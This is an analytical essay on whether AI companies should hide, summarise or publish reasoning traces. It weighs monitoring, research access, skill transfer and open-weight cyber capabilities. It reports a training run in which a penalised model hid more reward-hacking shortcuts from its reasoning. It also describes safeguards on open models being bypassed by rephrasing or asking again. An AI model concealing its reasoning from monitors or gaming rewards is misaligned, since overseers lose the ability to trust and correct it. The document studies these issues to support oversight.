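Some argue that showing traces makes monitoring worse. If customers can read a trace, they will complain about passages that are rude, alarming or embarrassing, and the company will be tempted to train the model not to write them. That training rewards the model for leaving things out of the trace, whether or not its behaviour changes, so a monitor that reads the trace has less evidence of what the model is doing. OpenAI used a version of this argument when it hid o1's traces.

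Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures on what such training can do. They come from an accident in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or ways to earn a good score without doing the task properly, also affected what a model wrote in its reasoning. The accident happened in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Argon itself.

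Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results. During training, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61 percent, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the signs in its solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46, while the trace came to look much cleaner.

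In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The accident is good evidence that penalising a trace can teach a model to leave things out, but not that showing traces to users leads to such penalties. The pressure came from the training process, so hiding the traces from users wouldn't have prevented it. A company can also publish traces without training them to look presentable, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A rule against training on the trace is what protects monitoring. Hiding traces makes that rule easier to follow, since fewer people will complain about what the model writes, but it also makes it harder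 for outsiders to tell whether the company is following the rule.

### Relying on the company's word

If only the company can read a model's traces, outsiders can't check the company's account of them or look for problems it missed. Hidden traces don't rule out honest reporting, since OpenAI and Google both disclosed unflattering results in autumn 2026. Public traces also wouldn't have revealed Google's accident, because the model was never part of a product.

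Outsiders look for such problems. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believe Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report this kind of change. Researchers can also discover problems long after a model's release. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its trace than any current model, but nobody knew this at first because the test for it didn't exist. If researchers have access to a model's raw traces, they can run new tests on them without waiting for the developer to do it.

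Hidden traces already affect what researchers study. Palod and colleagues used R1 because it provides its raw traces, unlike closed models. Several other studies of how people and models read traces also relied on R1 or other open-weight models, so their results are weaker evidence about the closed models that many people use. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found reasoning text in only 11.5 percent of their programming sessions, most of which used Anthropic's Claude Code, and the typical passage was 40 characters long. They had to rely mainly on the agents' messages to users to learn what the agents had planned.

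Summaries only partly meet researchers' needs. If a summary leaves out a shortcut, a researcher can't tell whether the original model or the summariser omitted it. Researchers comparing summaries across versions of a model also couldn't tell whether the newer raw traces revealed less of the model's reasoning, because the company might have changed the summariser too.

Giving vetted researchers the raw traces under an agreement would be more useful, and it would limit both copying by rivals and the number of people who might learn a sensitive technique. Anthropic has offered raw Claude 4 traces to selected customers, which shows that such an arrangement is practical. Google already gives outside groups access to its models for independent safety testing, though this doesn't necessarily involve reading raw traces.

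With vetted access, the company chooses the researchers, and those who need its permission for their next project may hesitate to publish something damaging. The arrangement would be more credible if an independent body chose the researchers, and if they could write their own prompts and publish without the company's approval. Even then, it would do little for ordinary users. A developer who wonders whether an agent ran the tests would still need to see the log from that session.

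## Does hiding or summarising traces keep the skill from users?

Users and researchers lose something when traces are hidden. That loss might be justified if hiding them kept sensitive techniques from people who would misuse them. In the shop repair, hiding the trace would remove the argument that ruled out a time-zone error. But the shop owner could still study the answer, ask the model to explain, read a summary if there is one, or switch to a model that shows its whole trace. Hiding the trace protects a technique only if people can't learn it in any of these ways.

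### Answers and follow-up questions

OpenAI trained o1 to repeat useful ideas from its trace in its answers, but said this only partly makes up for hiding the trace. How much of a method appears in the answer depends largely on the request. An explanation of a common divisor naturally mentions Euclid's algorithm, but a repaired sales report doesn't need to come with the theories the model rejected.

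In security work, the answer alone can be a worked example. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes a sample in which an approved user asks for a program that demonstrates a published software flaw. The model writes the program, a vulnerable practice server to run it on, and a document explaining the steps of the attack and how to prevent it. A student could run the program, change one part and see what happens. The trace would add the model's reasons and mistakes, but this user could still learn a lot without it.

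If the answer leaves the method out, the user can ask for it. The shop owner might ask how to find similar faults in future, and the model could explain the method without repeating itself as a raw trace does. Since the programmers who asked an assistant about concepts did well on their quiz, users may learn more from asking one good question than they would have from reading the trace.

Some models may refuse to repeat their internal reasoning, but they don't need to repeat it to teach someone how to find faults. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clear abuse while remaining helpful for education and defence, according to its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025).

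A company's safeguards can block a dangerous follow-up question as well as the original request. A raw trace may get past them, as when Qwen3-8B outlined ways to evade drug detection in its trace and then refused in its answer. Hiding traces probably does most to keep techniques from users in cases like this, where the model works out something and then declines to share it.

### Summaries

A short summary can still preserve a method, as the three lines on 1071 and 462 show. Anthropic also makes the first few lines more detailed on Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models to help developers improve their instructions.

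A company could instruct the summarising model to leave out sensitive techniques, much as OpenAI removed unsafe reasoning from o3-mini's summaries. Shortening the text would not be enough, so the protection would depend on the summarising model recognising dangerous techniques and removing them.

### Models that show everything

The more capable open-weight models are, the more they undermine efforts to hide traces. *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, shows that they have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. The gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

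Open-weight models lag behind closed ones by a similar amount in computer security. In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that it performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

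A few months can still make a large difference. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It never produced an attack that could run any code the attacker chose, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

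By September, however, an open-weight model could do much of this work. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete attacks without human help. Five months earlier, Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview, a model with the same kind of ability, to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the American institute also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in this field.

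If a model can solve a problem, its trace will often contain the technique. So a technique that only the newest closed models can find today may appear in about half a year in an open-weight model's trace, which anyone can read. Hiding closed models' traces does not delay access to techniques that open-weight models already use.

Open-weight models are also widely used, at least by volume. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that they handled 29 percent of tokens in June 2026, up from 11 percent in April, on a service that connects applications to many models. They received less than 4 percent of the spending. Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026) reports that their share of business traffic in an index from the data company Databricks rose from 7.3 percent in July to 30.9 percent in November.

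Fewer businesses use them than those shares might suggest. Fortune (2026) cites spending data showing that, of the businesses that paid for AI in July, 6.1 percent paid for platforms that serve open-source and Chinese models. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found in August that such models were still "far from the norm" in large companies. These findings are compatible with the earlier shares if a minority of customers use these cheap models heavily.

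Someone who wants to read a capable model's raw trace can easily do so, but nobody knows how many people do, and these figures don't measure it. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb and DoorDash among the companies using Chinese open-weight models, for work that includes customer assistance. Their customers probably never see the reasoning. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another congressional committee says much of this use is hard to track, because companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products.

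### Why learn a skill if the model can do the work?

Even if a technique reaches the user, they may not need to learn it, because they can ask the model again and may get a better result than they could produce themselves. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on unpatched versions for about $1,000 each. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that whoever breached several South Korean financial institutions in autumn 2026 used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model, though this doesn't show how much the attacker already knew.

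A user who has learned a skill keeps it despite a ban, new safeguards or the withdrawal of a model, and can use it without a conversation that a company could monitor.

A downloaded model can offer much the same independence. AISI points out that once weights are public, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Someone who has the weights can therefore keep asking. They need suitable hardware, though, and GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters, is far too large for an ordinary home computer. They could pay a hosting company to run it, but that would leave a record. The hardware obstacle may be temporary, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best systems within a year.

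A skill might also make someone better at using a model. In a simulated company network where a complete attack took 32 steps, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. Someone who understood the work might help a stuck model continue. A beginner might not notice that the model had gone wrong, just as novices in the laboratory trial may not have noticed wrong DNA sequences. For such users, having a model could make the skill more valuable. Nobody appears to have tested whether reading traces would teach enough to help.

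With any model, asking again also requires the user to know what to ask for. The shop owner who reads the trace sees that Saturday's correct total rules out a time-zone error, which they would probably never have thought to ask about. Even if they can't yet use the idea on their own, they can now look it up or ask for a lesson. With a sensitive technique, a pointer like this could be more useful than anything the reader remembers of the steps. Hiding the trace can keep users from getting that pointer, provided the answer doesn't mention the technique.

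### A rough estimate

A simple calculation can illustrate how the five conditions fit together. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose 1,000 people each read one raw trace of a sensitive task, and half of the traces contain the technique. Of the 500 people who read those, 100 can follow the technique, 10 learn it, and 3 can later apply it to new cases without the model.

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3

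So three people in 1,000 gain the skill. How much that matters depends on the fifth condition. They have gained almost nothing new if a free course teaches the same technique just as easily, but all three have something new if the technique appears nowhere else. The calculation also leaves out intent, and most people who learn to find software flaws will never attack anyone.

An average can be misleading because the people who most want a skill will study hardest. For these readers, the chances might be 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, in which case 50 in 1,000 would gain the skill.

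Changing what users see changes the first two chances most directly:

| What users see | Contains the technique | User can follow it | User learns it | User can apply it | People per 1,000 who gain the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace and answer | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Summary and answer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Answer only | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Raw trace without dangerous passages, and answer | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

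In this example, summaries spread the skill more widely than raw traces, because twice as many people can follow them and they leave out little. If summaries kept the technique only 20 percent of the time, 2.4 people would learn the skill from them, fewer than from raw traces. The figure for answers alone is probably too low for motivated users, who can ask follow-up questions and use other models.

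Vetted access mainly changes who reads the traces. Security professionals may be more likely than others to follow and apply a technique, but they are also more likely to know it already, so the fifth condition holds less often. Refusing a task makes the first condition less likely to hold for everyone, because there is no finished work to explain.

### Comparing the policies

Showing raw traces to everyone carries the most risk. It reveals techniques that users didn't ask for, including some from requests the model refused, and it gives rivals material for distillation. Students would get the reasons behind each step, though many would find the traces tiring to read. Defenders could see why a model flagged code as dangerous and which explanations it had rejected. This would help them judge whether a reported flaw is real.

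Summaries limit distillation more than they limit human learning. A student may learn better from a good summary than from the raw trace. Summaries serve defenders less well, because they might omit the doubt or failed test that would have shown a finding to be weak. Providing the full tool log would restore some of that evidence, but the log can also teach a technique.

Hiding traces entirely stops users from coming across a technique in them by accident. It does less to stop a determined person, who can ask for an explanation or use an open-weight model, so much of the disadvantage falls on people who mean no harm. Without the trace, a student has to think of the right question to ask, which is hardest for a beginner. Defenders who connect a model to their own tools still have a log of what it did, but they have to work out the reasons themselves.

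The guard models in the *TRACE* benchmark made too many mistakes to reliably remove only the dangerous passages from a trace. They had particular trouble finding the exact passage. Selective removal would be the best compromise if it worked, because students could still read nearly everything. In security, mistakes would probably affect students and defenders most, since their legitimate work looks so much like an attack.

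A simpler rule would be to withhold the trace whenever the model refuses a request. It wouldn't require a filter to find the dangerous passage, and it would cover cases like the one about drug detection. The user wouldn't see the model's full reasons for refusing, but the answer could summarise them. The rule wouldn't hide a dangerous method that appears in the trace when the model agrees to a request.

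Developers could show fuller traces to vetted defenders without showing them to everyone. Programmes that vet users already exist, although they control what a model will do rather than how much reasoning it shows. In May 2026, OpenAI described three levels of access to GPT-5.5 for security work. The standard model refuses to write a program that demonstrates a published flaw, or offers something safer, such as a tool that checks whether a system needs an update. For verified defenders, the model writes the program but declines to try it on a live system. A more permissive version for specialists will help with that too.

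Users with the fullest access face stricter identity checks and monitoring, and must protect their accounts against phishing. OpenAI says it still blocks malicious activity such as stealing passwords. OpenAI could offer these users raw traces with much less risk than publishing them, though an approved user could still misuse their account or have it stolen. OpenAI also wants the programme to support security education, but students are harder to accommodate because someone studying alone may have no employer or past work to show.

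Vetting can also be temporary. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai let vetted partners evaluate GLM-5.3 for two weeks before releasing its weights. Such a head start gives defenders time to repair flaws. A head start in learning techniques from traces would be less useful, because a technique still works on other programs after one flaw is repaired.

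### Limiting the task itself

Hiding a trace withholds only the account of how the model did a task. If the model has written a working attack, the user can do harm with it immediately, without understanding or remembering anything. In the invented estimate, three readers in 1,000 learn the technique, but every user whose request succeeds has the finished attack. A company that hides the trace but lets the model complete the task therefore leaves the larger danger in place.

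Refusing the task prevents that harm and leaves users much less to learn from, because the model produces no attack to study and no tool log of a successful one. The same safeguards can also block a request for an explanation. Refusal affects fewer people than hiding all traces from everyone, since a student with a faulty sales report can still read the full trace.

Refusals can't keep every sensitive technique out of traces. OpenAI notes that attack and defence often depend on the same knowledge, and it doesn't think that restricting knowledge or vetting users is enough on its own. A rule strict enough to keep such knowledge out of every trace would stop models from repairing software.

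Refusals also delay defenders who need help quickly, and some defenders turn to open-weight models instead. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence built against one attack can stop millions of others. A critic quoted in the same article calls this overstated because criminals can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

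Attackers can use the same models, and refusals do little to stop them. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's security tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Limits on dangerous tasks therefore matter most for work that only closed models can do, and by current measures open models catch up in about half a year.
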